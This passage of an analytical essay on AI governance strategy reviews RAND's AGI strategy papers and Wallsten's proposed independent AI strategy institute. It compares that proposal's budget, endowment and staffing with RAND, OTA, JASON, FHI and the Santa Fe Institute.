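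Rideout conflicts with the best-known proposal from outside RAND. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. This works only if data centres stay vulnerable, while Rideout would protect them. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the sabotage would come before the other side had attacked anyone, which makes it closer to preventive war than to retaliation. Mueller had already examined the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later proposed a different way to avoid threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, based on restraint and assurances from both sides as well as resilience.

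An anonymous critic, in *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), challenges the nuclear analogy itself. Frelinger and Mueller expect the benefits of AGI to spread slowly, because organisations take time to change and other countries can catch up. The critic replies that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. Forty bombers that survive an attack can destroy 40 cities however many bombers the enemy has, but a country whose AI survives an attack may still fall too far behind to catch up.

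The capability gap that a delay creates depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months behind has half its rival's capability. If AI starts to improve itself and the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay leaves it with one sixty-fourth.

This objection is serious, but it does not make Rideout useless. A country with inferior AI would still have submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and its rival's lead would not be decisive until the rival could disarm them. Protecting those submarines and their communications against AI may therefore matter more than protecting data centres. The analogy also has a gap that the critic does not mention. Wohlstetter wanted bombers to survive so that they could punish an attacker, but a surviving data centre cannot be used by itself to punish an attacker, so most of Rideout's deterrent effect has to come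 from convincing the attacker that it will gain little.

### Seven strategies and a plan to postpone the choice

Other RAND researchers have tried to set out the full range of choices. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) thought the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan dealt with short- and medium-term steps but left the country without a comprehensive strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, they compared six possible strategies and identified several steps worth taking under any of them.

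RAND followed with a longer paper in 2026 on securing American advantage along an uncertain path to superintelligence. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists the paper's seven strategies in *Import AI 473*.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
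| Preparedness | Rely on informal coordination, gradual release and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if necessary |
| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements where some people could survive |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

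This use of "deterrence" is very different from Brodie's, since a plan to destroy foreign programmes before they succeed amounts to preventive war.

The best strategy depends on five unknowns, including how close the danger is, whether countries can restrain themselves and whether one country can gain a decisive lead. RAND therefore proposes a policy called "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep as many strategies open as possible. The government would fund safety research, learn to monitor computing power at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements and write emergency plans.

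Verification tools are a good example of why keeping options open is attractive. They take years to develop, and without them a moratorium would be impossible even if everyone came to want one. But pursuing some options makes others harder. A government that spends years suppressing China's AI industry will find it harder to invite China into a consortium. And because companies keep developing AI while governments decide on a strategy, keeping options open at some point also becomes a choice to let the race continue.

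The comparison would be more useful with costs attached. Wohlstetter's team gave each basing system the same $40 billion and counted what it could destroy. RAND has made at least one attempt of this kind for AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a future of AI assistants with one of autonomous agents. Giving up the agents until 2045 would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 6 to 14 per cent of today's GDP each year. Whether this is worth paying depends on how likely one thinks autonomous agents are to cause a catastrophe, and a risk of even a few per cent might be enough to justify it.

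In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for goals that people on all sides could accept, and proposed two. The first is to create institutions and technology that let people live alongside AI while keeping real control over their lives. The second is a security system stable enough to give rival powers time to build these. The longer paper turned the same two goals into the first parts of Freedom of Action, so RAND's researchers are at least building on each other's work.

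A supporter of American dominance and a supporter of a moratorium can both endorse stability but disagree about how to achieve it. The first thinks it comes from a large American lead, while the second thinks pursuing such a lead would destroy it. Before this paper appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark had attacked the first view in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling a strategy he attributed to RAND and to Anthropic's chief executive fundamentally flawed and against American interests. By 2026 RAND was publishing too many competing strategies for that criticism to apply to the institution as a whole.

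### Borrowed concepts and signs of use

Much of this theory adapts earlier ideas. Rideout applies the idea of a survivable force to data centres. RAND has published a mathematical model of the decision to speed up AGI development, in which each country weighs the advantage of being first against the risks. RAND described the result to its newsletter readers as a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle its own mathematicians devised in 1950. FHI's researchers had modelled AI races similarly by 2016. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the approach by letting risks such as misuse build up over time, and finds that these accumulating risks could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

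The more original work treats a rogue AI, rather than a government, as the adversary. Cold War strategists could at least assume that Soviet leaders wanted their cities to survive. The Robot Insurgency players asked for an analysis of what a rogue AI might want and how to talk to it, and earlier theories of deterrence offer little help with that. RAND has identified the question but has not yet produced a concept as useful for answering it as the second strike was for planning bomber forces.

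There is less evidence that anyone has acted on the work. Serving officials from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies played in the Robot Insurgency games, so some of the ideas have reached people who could use them. Their attendance is a much weaker sign of influence than the Air Staff's attention to Wohlstetter's basing study. No public record shows a department adopting Rideout or writing a contingency plan because of a game.

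Clark's summary shows that a founder of a leading AI developer reads RAND's strategy papers, but not that his company has changed anything because of them. Clark thought American policy in September 2026 most resembled acceleration, and compared it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

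## The 2026 proposal for an independent AI strategy institute

By 2026 RAND's researchers had proposed several AI strategies without settling what they meant by AGI. Scott Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks most people working on AI governance have a similar problem. In March 2026 he proposed an institute to work on this problem. It would have fourteen resident researchers, cost about $12 million a year, and be independent of governments, universities and AI companies.

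### The concepts Wallsten thinks are missing

Terms such as "second strike" and "crisis stability" helped nuclear strategists see where they disagreed. Wallsten finds no comparable terms for AI and points out that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. People use it to mean research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, making ordinary AI products reliable, or designing institutions to oversee AI development.

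He thinks this confusion helps explain why international AI summits have achieved so little. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain refused to sign the declaration because it did too little on governance and security, while the United States refused because it went too far towards regulation. Both governments seem to have understood the text but wanted opposite things. Better concepts might have helped them find a narrower agreement, but the conflict would have remained.

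The institute would begin by identifying the risks from AI development that neither markets nor national laws can handle. It would also study how earlier attempts to govern other technologies turned out, since there is very little research on the subject.

Another of its questions concerns *verification*, or checking that countries or companies are keeping an agreement. Satellites once counted missile launchers, but they can't inspect the training of an AI model. Inspectors might still learn something from cloud companies' records, data centres' electricity use and the movement of chips through the supply chain. Wallsten asks whether such partial checks could support a partial agreement.

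He also asks what stability would mean when companies can copy and use AI software within hours, and thousands of companies are involved as well as dozens of governments. Competition might even make AI safer in some ways. For example, with many developers, one company's failure does less damage, and outsiders can examine openly published models for flaws.

Some rules may do more harm than good. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Wallsten cites reports that at least $1 billion of restricted chips reached China after April 2025, at prices 50 per cent above normal. The restrictions raise Chinese companies' costs but also encourage China to make its own chips. The institute would try to measure such effects and identify risks that governments cannot prevent and should prepare for.

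Wallsten lists four main products. The institute would publish an annual assessment of whether AI companies' safety policies actually restrain them, maintain a library of mathematical models of AI competition, write scenarios for regulators and legislators, and investigate governance failures so that people could at least agree on what had happened. Wallsten argued in a later article, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, that the White House's policy framework dealt with the questions people already had the tools to answer. He thought the government was answering the harder ones through uncoordinated actions.

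### Fourteen scholars and no programme directors

The institute would employ ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers as *resident scholars*, meaning that it would be their main employer. Another 20 to 30 people a year would visit for three to six months each, so that professors could take part without giving up their university posts. If 25 visitors stayed for an average of four and a half months, they would do about 40 per cent of the institute's research.

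Wallsten wants no programme directors. Each scholar would choose what to study within a set of shared questions, and he says Schelling, Wohlstetter, Brodie and Kahn worked as peers in a similar way. This description fits Schelling's essays better than Wohlstetter's bomber study, which took a team of four about three years. Wallsten cites a 2004 study of six interdisciplinary research centres, which found that most were "loosely connected individuals searching for intersections". A flat structure seems likely to make scholars even less connected.

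It also leaves the annual assessment of company policies without an obvious author. Somebody would have to read every company's policy each year, apply the same tests and ask for missing details. Scholars who can choose their own subjects may not want to do this more than once. The other 12 permanent staff would be three leaders, five administrators and four people who handle editing, external affairs and events, so there would be no research assistants.

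One of the proposal's better ideas is to hire a senior and a junior editor to help scholars restructure their papers so that officials can read the originals. Many think tanks have communications staff who write simplified versions, which Wallsten thinks usually lose the caveats that made the research valuable. One external affairs officer would track upcoming decisions. If a Senate committee were due to consider export controls in three weeks, the officer would make sure its staff had the institute's paper on the subject.

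Wallsten would put the institute outside any large city because he fears that in Washington or Brussels every new employee would be expected to network. RAND's early years in Santa Monica give this view some support. But Wohlstetter's team spent months presenting its own figures to sceptical officers, whereas Wallsten would let scholars who dislike briefings leave them to the director and the external affairs officer. An official with a hard question about a model would then put it to someone who had not built the model.

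### What the institute would cost

Wallsten's budget is for a fully staffed institute, in 2026 dollars.

| Part of the budget | Main items | $ million a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Research | Resident scholars 3.0, visitors 1.5, computing and data 0.3 | 4.80 |
| Editing and events | Workshops 0.8, editors and external affairs 0.62, website and logistics 0.15 | 1.57 |
| Leadership and administration | Three leaders 1.15, other staff 1.0, board and outside reviews 0.3 | 2.45 |
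| Premises and other costs | Premises 0.8, reserve 0.8, staff benefits 0.7, travel 0.5 | 2.80 |
| **Total** | | **11.62** |

The sums are correct, but the $1.5 million for visitors looks too small. Wallsten would pay each visitor $50,000 to $75,000, plus travel and housing. The money would cover 30 visitors at the lowest rate or 20 at the highest, with nothing left for travel or housing.

Wallsten wants AI companies to pay for the institute with a $250 million endowment, which he says would fund it permanently. Spending 5 per cent of the endowment would provide $12.5 million in the first year, a little more than the institute needs. But if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the same institute will cost about $15.6 million after ten years and $21 million after twenty. To keep up, the fund would have to earn about 8 per cent a year after fees, 5 per cent for the institute and 3 per cent to offset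 inflation. The table shows what happens if it earns less.

| Return above inflation | What $250 million can provide each year for ever | Endowment needed to provide $11.62 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $12.5 million | $232 million |
| 4% | $10.0 million | $291 million |
| 3% | $7.5 million | $387 million |

A fund earning 3 per cent above inflation would therefore be much too small to last for ever. This may not matter much, because an institute that spent its full budget every year would take about 35 years to use up the $250 million, longer than either OTA or FHI existed. If the donors wanted only fifteen years of work, about the time Wallsten thinks nuclear strategists needed to develop their main concepts, about $139 million would be enough.

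### The donor rules

The endowment would go into an irrevocable trust, so donors could not take their money back. Wallsten adds that donors should have no seats on the board and no veto. Trustees' terms would end in different years so that nobody could replace the whole board at once, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public.

His precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's and Instagram's decisions about users' posts. Meta, which owns both platforms, gave the board an irrevocable trust of $130 million and added $150 million in 2022. Meta could not take back the original gift, but it could have declined to add more. A trust protects an institute from its donors only while the money lasts, which is a good argument for making the first gift large.

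Wallsten acknowledges that founders have the most influence at the beginning, when they choose the board and write the rules. The institute's founders would probably include two or three AI companies, since he expects them to provide much of the initial money. It would be safer if people with no ties to the companies chose the first trustees.

The rules also do not cover damage to the institute's reputation from a donor's conduct. In July 2019, prosecutors brought sex-trafficking charges against Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had given money to many scientists and research centres. The Santa Fe Institute responded by donating $25,000 to a local crisis treatment centre. A ban on returning gifts protects researchers from an angry donor, but it could cause difficulty if the institute itself wanted to give the money back.

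A more serious problem is that Wallsten's detailed budget includes no endowment income. It relies on foundations, government research grants and membership fees from companies and public agencies, perhaps with a smaller endowment of $50 million that would cover about a fifth of the costs. The institute would then have to keep raising money, and a company that disliked its findings could stop paying. Much of the independence Wallsten promises therefore depends on the large endowment.

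### Five years to show results

In its first year, the institute would spend $3 million to $5 million and hire a director and three or four scholars. It would spend $6 million to $9 million a year in the second and third years, and reach full size in the fourth or fifth. The first five years would cost $35 million to $47 million in total.

Wallsten proposes revising the institute's design or closing it if, after five years, its research has not demonstrably informed a single decision by a government, regulator or company. Outside reviewers with no stake in its survival would assess its usefulness. Very few bodies in this field have started with such a test.

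The test probably comes too early and is too easy to pass. The institute would have had its full staff for only a year or two. RAND began in March 1946, and five years later Wohlstetter had not yet started the bomber study, so a reviewer looking for influence on nuclear strategy might have closed RAND at that point. An institute could also pass by persuading a single regulator to use one paragraph of its work. Reviewers could instead ask whether people outside the institute were using its concepts to reach conclusions they would not otherwise have reached, and review it again after ten years.

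Wallsten does not say who would decide to close the institute or where the remaining money would go. With an irrevocable endowment, no donor could force the trustees to close the institute, so they would need clear instructions on both points from the start.

### Forty years of the Santa Fe Institute

Wallsten's model is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, a private centre for research on complex systems such as economies, cities and epidemics. George Cowan, a chemist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, founded it in 1984 with a group that included the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann recalled that they wanted an open, international institute that did no classified work and was not run by the government, though it could accept government research grants.

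Wallsten writes that Cowan and Gell-Mann began with a summer workshop, showed that it produced valuable work and then raised the endowment. German's *Conception to birth* instead describes two workshops in the autumn of 1984, for which about 90 per cent of the people invited accepted. The founders hoped for an endowment of $250 million to $300 million but never got it, and the institute's entire budget in 1985 was $83,000.

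Because money was short, the founders also had to settle for a small building in a residential area instead of the gigantic campus they had imagined between Los Alamos and Santa Fe, as Li Vigni describes in *Computing complex systems* (2025).

The Santa Fe Institute's first substantial money came from sponsors with their own reasons to pay. The Department of Energy's head of research, whom Cowan knew from a White House advisory council, arranged $250,000 a year for four years, and the National Science Foundation matched it. Citicorp had lost heavily in Latin America, and the bank's incoming chief executive, John Reed, wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen the trouble. In 1987 he paid for a workshop for ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists, then committed $1 million over four years to a research programme on the economy. Wallsten's institute might likewise raise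 its first money more easily by offering to study a problem that already worries a potential sponsor than by asking for an endowment.

The Santa Fe Institute's fundraising remained modest for decades. For its thirtieth anniversary, it ran a campaign to raise $30 million by the end of 2016. At the end of 2024, it had net assets of about $84 million. Its founders had wanted $250 million in 1984, or roughly $750 million in 2024 prices.

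Wallsten gives the Santa Fe Institute's annual budget as $11.4 million in 2022 and $9.2 million in 2023, about the scale of his own plan, but those figures are its income. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show that it spent $15.4 million in 2022, $16.7 million in 2023 and $17 million in 2024, nearly 50% more than Wallsten's institute would spend.

That does not mean Wallsten's budget is too small. The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI In Depth* reports an average of 30 resident professors and postdoctoral researchers, and another 110 scientists based elsewhere. The institute therefore spends about $570,000 per resident researcher, compared with $830,000 in Wallsten's plan. Salaries are similar. Wallsten allows an average of $250,000 for a senior scholar, including benefits, and several Santa Fe professors earned between $188,000 and $292,000 in 2024 before benefits.

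The Santa Fe Institute's income varies widely from year to year. According to ProPublica, it received $57.8 million in 2021, $9.2 million in 2023 and $51.8 million in 2024. Wallsten found recurring deficits in 2022 and 2023, but from 2021 to 2024 the institute took in about twice what it spent. An institute that depends on occasional large gifts needs a big reserve for the years between them. The $800,000 a year in Wallsten's budget would cover only about 25 days of spending.

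Donations and the value of investments can fall at the same time. In *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*, Grant reported that the institute froze salaries, postponed renovations and renegotiated visitors' fees during the financial crisis of 2008, when about two-thirds of its money came from private sources. A large endowment would have helped, but its value would have fallen that year too.

The Santa Fe Institute is good evidence that a small, independent research centre can last for forty years, but much weaker evidence that one can influence governments, because it has mostly not tried. Wallsten quotes its operating principles, written by the novelist Cormac McCarthy, in which the institute says it has "in general avoided becoming involved in matters of policy".

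### Does the institute need access to AI models?

Wallsten says the institute's scholars would not need access to companies' models or training data. He points out that Schelling and Wohlstetter did not need enriched uranium, only a general knowledge of how destructive nuclear weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what the people involved wanted. Working without access would also keep the institute from depending on companies' goodwill.

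But Wohlstetter's team also relied on secret data, and RAND's errors over the missile gap became harder to correct once the CIA stopped sending it estimates. For AI, one of the most important numbers is how much AI speeds up AI research, which affects whether a six-month lead is a minor advantage or a decisive one. Companies know far more about this than outsiders do. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's writing on the subject. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on material that Wallsten's scholars would not have had: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

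The annual assessment of safety policies would also suffer. Outsiders can learn a good deal from published documents. Wallsten cites a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's safety policy which found that the chief executive could override safety decisions. He also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a categorical promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. But OpenAI's policy doesn't show whether its chief executive has ever overruled the safety staff. Assessors can't tell whether the rules restrain a company without seeing what it does when following them is expensive.

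Wallsten is right that access requires concessions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An institute that promised independent findings could hardly accept those terms.

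The terms have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims and build trust.

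Wallsten's institute could probably rely on these evaluators for much of what it needs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Strategists can therefore learn something useful from a report by evaluators with access to confidential information. The institute could also ask evaluators to include its own questions, such as whether a company had ever delayed a model because of its safety policy.

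Most of Wallsten's programme would work without special access, including the history of earlier regimes and the theory of stability. The annual assessment would need that access, at least in the form he describes.

### Government institutes, a UN panel and a "CERN for AI"

Several governments already have AI institutes, and Wallsten cites two of them to argue that his proposed institute should be private. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside its federal standards agency, with a $10 million budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary linked its earlier work to censorship. Britain's AI Safety Institute had £100 million and a strong technical staff. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Wallsten sees the change as a sign of narrower aims.

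He goes too far in calling the American institute "dismantled". In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become its director, though the title describes government testing as broken. The British institute was also still researching broad subjects. In June 2026 its researchers and colleagues at Oxford published a study finding that AI could out-persuade champion debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). A new government can clearly change such an institute's purpose within months, but the work does not necessarily stop.

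Two other proposals, both from the Federation of American Scientists, would give the American government more capacity. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for an enlarged version of the renamed institute, with secure computers and a role in emergencies. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* would create a federally funded research and development centre at the Commerce Department, which an outside organisation would run under a long-term government contract. The laboratory would develop ways to test models and help officials write and enforce export controls.

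Executive Order 14409 provides for secret testing of AI models and has the government choose "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticizes the lack of criteria for these partners and suggests that the Defense Department bring in federally funded centres as outside assessors.

All these bodies would mainly answer technical questions. Wallsten's better argument against relying on them is that a testing institute tends to study what it can measure. Its staff may be able to show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but they have little reason to spend years studying how China would respond to an American rule about such models.

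The United Nations set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, modelled on its climate panel. The panel summarises other people's research. The separate International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped to write, has a similar purpose. The 2026 edition recorded that twelve companies had published or updated safety policies in 2025, but no research existed to show whether the policies reduced risk. Wallsten would like his institute to produce some of the research that such panels need.

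Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are on a much larger scale. CERN is the European physics laboratory where many countries share equipment that none of them would build alone. Wallsten cites a survey that found fourteen proposals for something similar in AI, from shared computing centres to international laboratories for safety testing. The most detailed includes 3,000 staff and a budget of €35 billion, more than 3,000 times the annual cost of his institute. Governments might want such a laboratory for other reasons, but they do not need one to study how countries compete. They would also have to agree on where to build it, who would pay for it and who would control it. Wallsten's scholars are supposed to study some of these same questions.

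### Could existing institutions do the work?

Wallsten devotes part of his paper to reasons he might be wrong. The most obvious alternative to a new institute is to use existing institutions, but he argues that they have other missions, depend on short-term grants, and lack the combination of independence, technical knowledge and long-term funding that the work requires.

This reply would be more convincing if he had examined the closest competitors. His table of institutions includes Meta's Oversight Board and the OECD, but not RAND or the Centre for the Governance of AI. He still calls the centre Oxford's in the text, though it became independent in 2021.

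Wallsten's claim that no institution is dedicated to building a strategic vocabulary for AI was also out of date when he made it, or soon afterwards. RAND had its AGI centre, the comparison of strategies by Mazarr and Agachi, and the Rideout proposal by Frelinger and Mueller. In the same month as Wallsten's paper, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a friendly commentary that found new insights in the shared goals Predd and colleagues had suggested. The commentary shows that people in China are reading RAND's attempts to create a shared vocabulary, though it does not show that one exists.

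A donor could also solve the problem of short grants by giving an existing centre a longer one. Ten years at $6 million a year would cost $60 million, far less than the endowment Wallsten wants, and the centre would already have staff, accountants and contacts in government. But a centre at RAND would still belong to a larger organisation with other clients to please, and other centres would have to build up their theoretical work alongside their current projects. The case for a new institute depends on whether avoiding these pressures is worth the extra money and the years it would take to set up.

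### Would several institutes be better than one?

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment have proposed governing AI through many overlapping bodies. Wallsten replies that the bodies would need common concepts to work together. He argues that research should start in one institute rather than several, because there are too few good people to spread among them. He writes that nuclear strategy came mainly from one institution and then spread.

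That gives RAND too much credit, since Brodie, Schelling and the arms controllers at Harvard and MIT developed important ideas outside it. RAND helped by bringing such people together for a while, but they did not all need to work there permanently.

A single institute can also miss a mistake because everyone there shares the same assumptions, as happened at RAND with the missile gap. Wallsten's visitors would bring some outside opinions, but the institute would choose whom to invite. A cheap safeguard would be to pay a rival group elsewhere a few hundred thousand dollars a year to criticise the institute's main conclusions.

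### Do governments need new concepts before they regulate?

Many experts think governments can adapt rules they already know. Wallsten cites proposals, based on aviation and shipping, that would let a country's companies sell abroad only if the country met international standards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests an agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor and harmonise national rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop AI, rather than particular models or uses, because American law has regulated companies for centuries.

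Wallsten replies that nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know which of these models to adapt. This is unconvincing for some rules. A government does not need a theory of strategic stability to require, for example, that companies register their most powerful AI systems. His reply is stronger for international agreements, where a rule that one country follows and its rival secretly breaks might be worse than no rule.

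According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House issued an order on advanced AI on 1 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the next day, and two members of Congress released a draft bill the same week. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan.

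Even if someone had paid for Wallsten's institute in 2026, it would not have reached full size until about 2030. Its first useful job would probably be to study how such rules were working, and it would have to start collecting evidence before they took effect. If a new standards body began testing models in 2028, for example, researchers could see whether the time companies spent on safety tests had changed, provided they had recorded it in 2026 and 2027. If they started in 2030, they would have to rely on what company staff remembered.

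### Is AI one problem?

Wallsten takes seriously the possibility that there is no theory of AI governance because there is no single problem for one to explain. Nuclear strategists wanted to prevent one recognisable disaster that only a few governments could cause. AI has millions of users, and its possible harms range from fraud to war. Perhaps governments should handle AI as they have handled the internet, through technical standards, competition and separate laws for separate harms.

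He answers that the internet also produced failures that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct. He adds that $12 million a year is small compared with the harm of needing better concepts in ten years and not having them. This argument is not enough on its own, because it would justify almost any cheap research on a large danger. The research also has to be likely to help, and an institute of fourteen people that studies every question on Wallsten's list might not get far with any of them.

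Critics also warn that AI rules could strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply, or that controlling AI would mean controlling computing in general. These are reasons to be careful about regulation more than reasons not to study it, and Wallsten has put them on the research agenda. He says he would consider it a success if the institute concluded that some risks were better left alone.

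The institute could answer much of the objection by choosing a narrower problem for its first five years. It could study, for example, whether the United States and China could verify a limit on the largest training runs. That question involves identifiable opponents and physical equipment that can be counted, and a government that wanted such an agreement could use the answer. Wallsten already plans to start with two or three questions, and his first three or four scholars could hardly cover more.

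## What the bodies have in common, where they differ, and what that means for staffing an AI body

The bodies hired similar people but differed a good deal in who paid them, who read their work and who could close them. The table compares them, with budgets not adjusted for inflation. CSET's budget is Wallsten's estimate.

| Body | Legal form | Main sponsor | Peak staff and budget | Secrets | Main reader | Lifespan | Closure or worst crisis |
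|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early RAND | Independent nonprofit | US Air Force | 1,100 staff, over $20m a year (1962) | Yes | Air Force, then defense secretary | Since 1946 | Leak of the Pentagon Papers, 1971 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Pentagon office | Defense Department | About 12 staff, $20m a year | Yes | Defense secretary | 1973–2025, reportedly revived | Secretary abolished it |
| OTA | Agency of Congress | Congress | 143 permanent staff, $21m a year | For some studies | Committee chairs | 1972–1995 | New majority ended its funding |
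| JASON | Academics under contract | Pentagon, then several agencies | About 50 part-time members | Yes | Agencies that pay | Since 1960 | Lost its main contract in 2002 and 2019 |
| FHI | Oxford institute | Private donors | About 40 staff, several million pounds a year | No | Researchers and donors | 2005–2024 | Faculty froze hiring, then closed it |
| CSET | Georgetown centre | Open Philanthropy at first | Over 30 staff, $8–10m a year | No | Congress and officials | Since 2019 | None so far |
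| RAND's AGI centre | Part of RAND | Private gifts, RAND's own income | Not published | Not for its published games | Federal officials | Since 2023 | Dispute over RAND's role in the 2023 AI order |
| Wallsten's institute | Independent, with a trust | AI companies, if they agree | 26 staff, $11.6m a year | No | Regulators and legislators | Proposed | – |

One authority decided each of the three closures: a defense secretary, a new majority in Congress or a university faculty. RAND and JASON also fell out with sponsors, but others were willing to fund them. But survival is a poor measure of usefulness. RAND did its most influential work on nuclear strategy while it depended almost entirely on the Air Force.

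### One sponsor or several

RAND's early years are the best argument for having one sponsor. The Air Force needed answers about how to organise its bombers, and analysts could move between projects without negotiating a new contract each time. JASON's history is an argument for having several sponsors, since another office stepped in both times its main sponsor left.

Having more sponsors makes a body more likely to survive only if any one of them could fund it alone. Suppose each sponsor has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year. A body with one sponsor has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. With two independent sponsors, the chance is 59 per cent if either could pay for everything, but 13 per cent if the body needs both. JASON's sponsors in 2019 were less independent than they looked, because they all relied on the same contract.

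A body can be more believable when it is funded by two sponsors who distrust each other. In the late 1970s, American carmakers disputed the science behind pollution rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency doubted the carmakers' research. An engine company executive and an agency official persuaded both sides to fund the Health Effects Institute, at about $3 million a year each. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes how the institute works. The sponsors approve the board's members, but the board then acts independently. A committee reviews each finished study, and the institute prints the committee's criticism with the study.

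The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993 and found its research good but not relevant or timely enough. It recommended that the institute find more sponsors. The founding agreement had no provision for increasing the budget, which stayed near $6 million for about twenty years while American prices roughly doubled.

Guston calls such institutions *boundary organisations*. They bring scientists and officials together, produce things both can use, such as a shared model, and answer separately to each side. He thought OTA had stayed neutral for a similar reason, because it had to satisfy both political parties. That helps explain how OTA lasted 23 years even though, as Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* recalls, the management writer Peter Drucker had called it guaranteed "to be a fiasco". But all of OTA's money came from one source, which the majority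 party controlled.

An AI body could copy the Health Effects Institute by taking half its money from the government and half from AI companies. The companies might have less reason to keep paying than carmakers did. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to show that their products did not threaten public health, and American AI developers have no comparable federal duty.

### Residents or part-time experts

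Diana Rhoten of the SSRC, an American social science council, studied why research centres that mix disciplines so often disappoint. The study took place between January 2002 and June 2003, according to Rhoten and Parker's *Risks and Rewards of an Interdisciplinary Research Path*. The centres had plenty of money and enthusiasm, but most had chosen a broad theme such as "global climate change" and then listed the disciplines to include, without first settling on a problem. An engineer, a physicist and a policy analyst might call themselves co-investigators yet work almost entirely apart.

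About 30 per cent of the researchers thought their affiliation had not helped their careers or had hurt them. Those who could join and leave projects freely reported more progress. Centres with fewer than 20 affiliates produced more collaborations that created new knowledge than larger centres did. Wallsten's institute would have fewer than 20 people if only its 14 residents were counted, but more than 20 with its 20 to 30 visitors a year. Rhoten recommended permanent centres with stable leadership, where researchers come for short, intensive stays suited to the project.

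JASON works much like this. But Rhoten relied heavily on academics' own accounts of their progress, and academics who have to satisfy a university department have good reason to dislike long absences. She also did not test whether officials used the research. A long study like Wohlstetter's still needs a resident team.

Wohlstetter's team did follow Rhoten's other piece of advice, since all four authors worked on the same problem, where to base the bombers. FHI's residents had time and freedom but seldom shared a problem that narrow. Choosing the question well may therefore matter more than whether the staff are permanent.

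### Secret or public work

Secrecy gave RAND, JASON and Marshall's office data that outsiders lacked, and let them criticise their sponsors bluntly. It also made mistakes harder to correct. RAND's analysts went on believing in a large Soviet missile force partly because they could no longer see the estimates that contradicted this. OTA's public paper on missile defence had critics within days, and readers could judge the argument for themselves.

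Ideas about rivalry also have to reach the rival. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, the political scientist Haas (1992) defined an *epistemic community* as a network of experts whom governments accept as authorities on a subject. Members may come from different professions, but they share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and problems they want to solve. Haas argued that these communities have the most influence when officials are too uncertain to work out their own country's interests.

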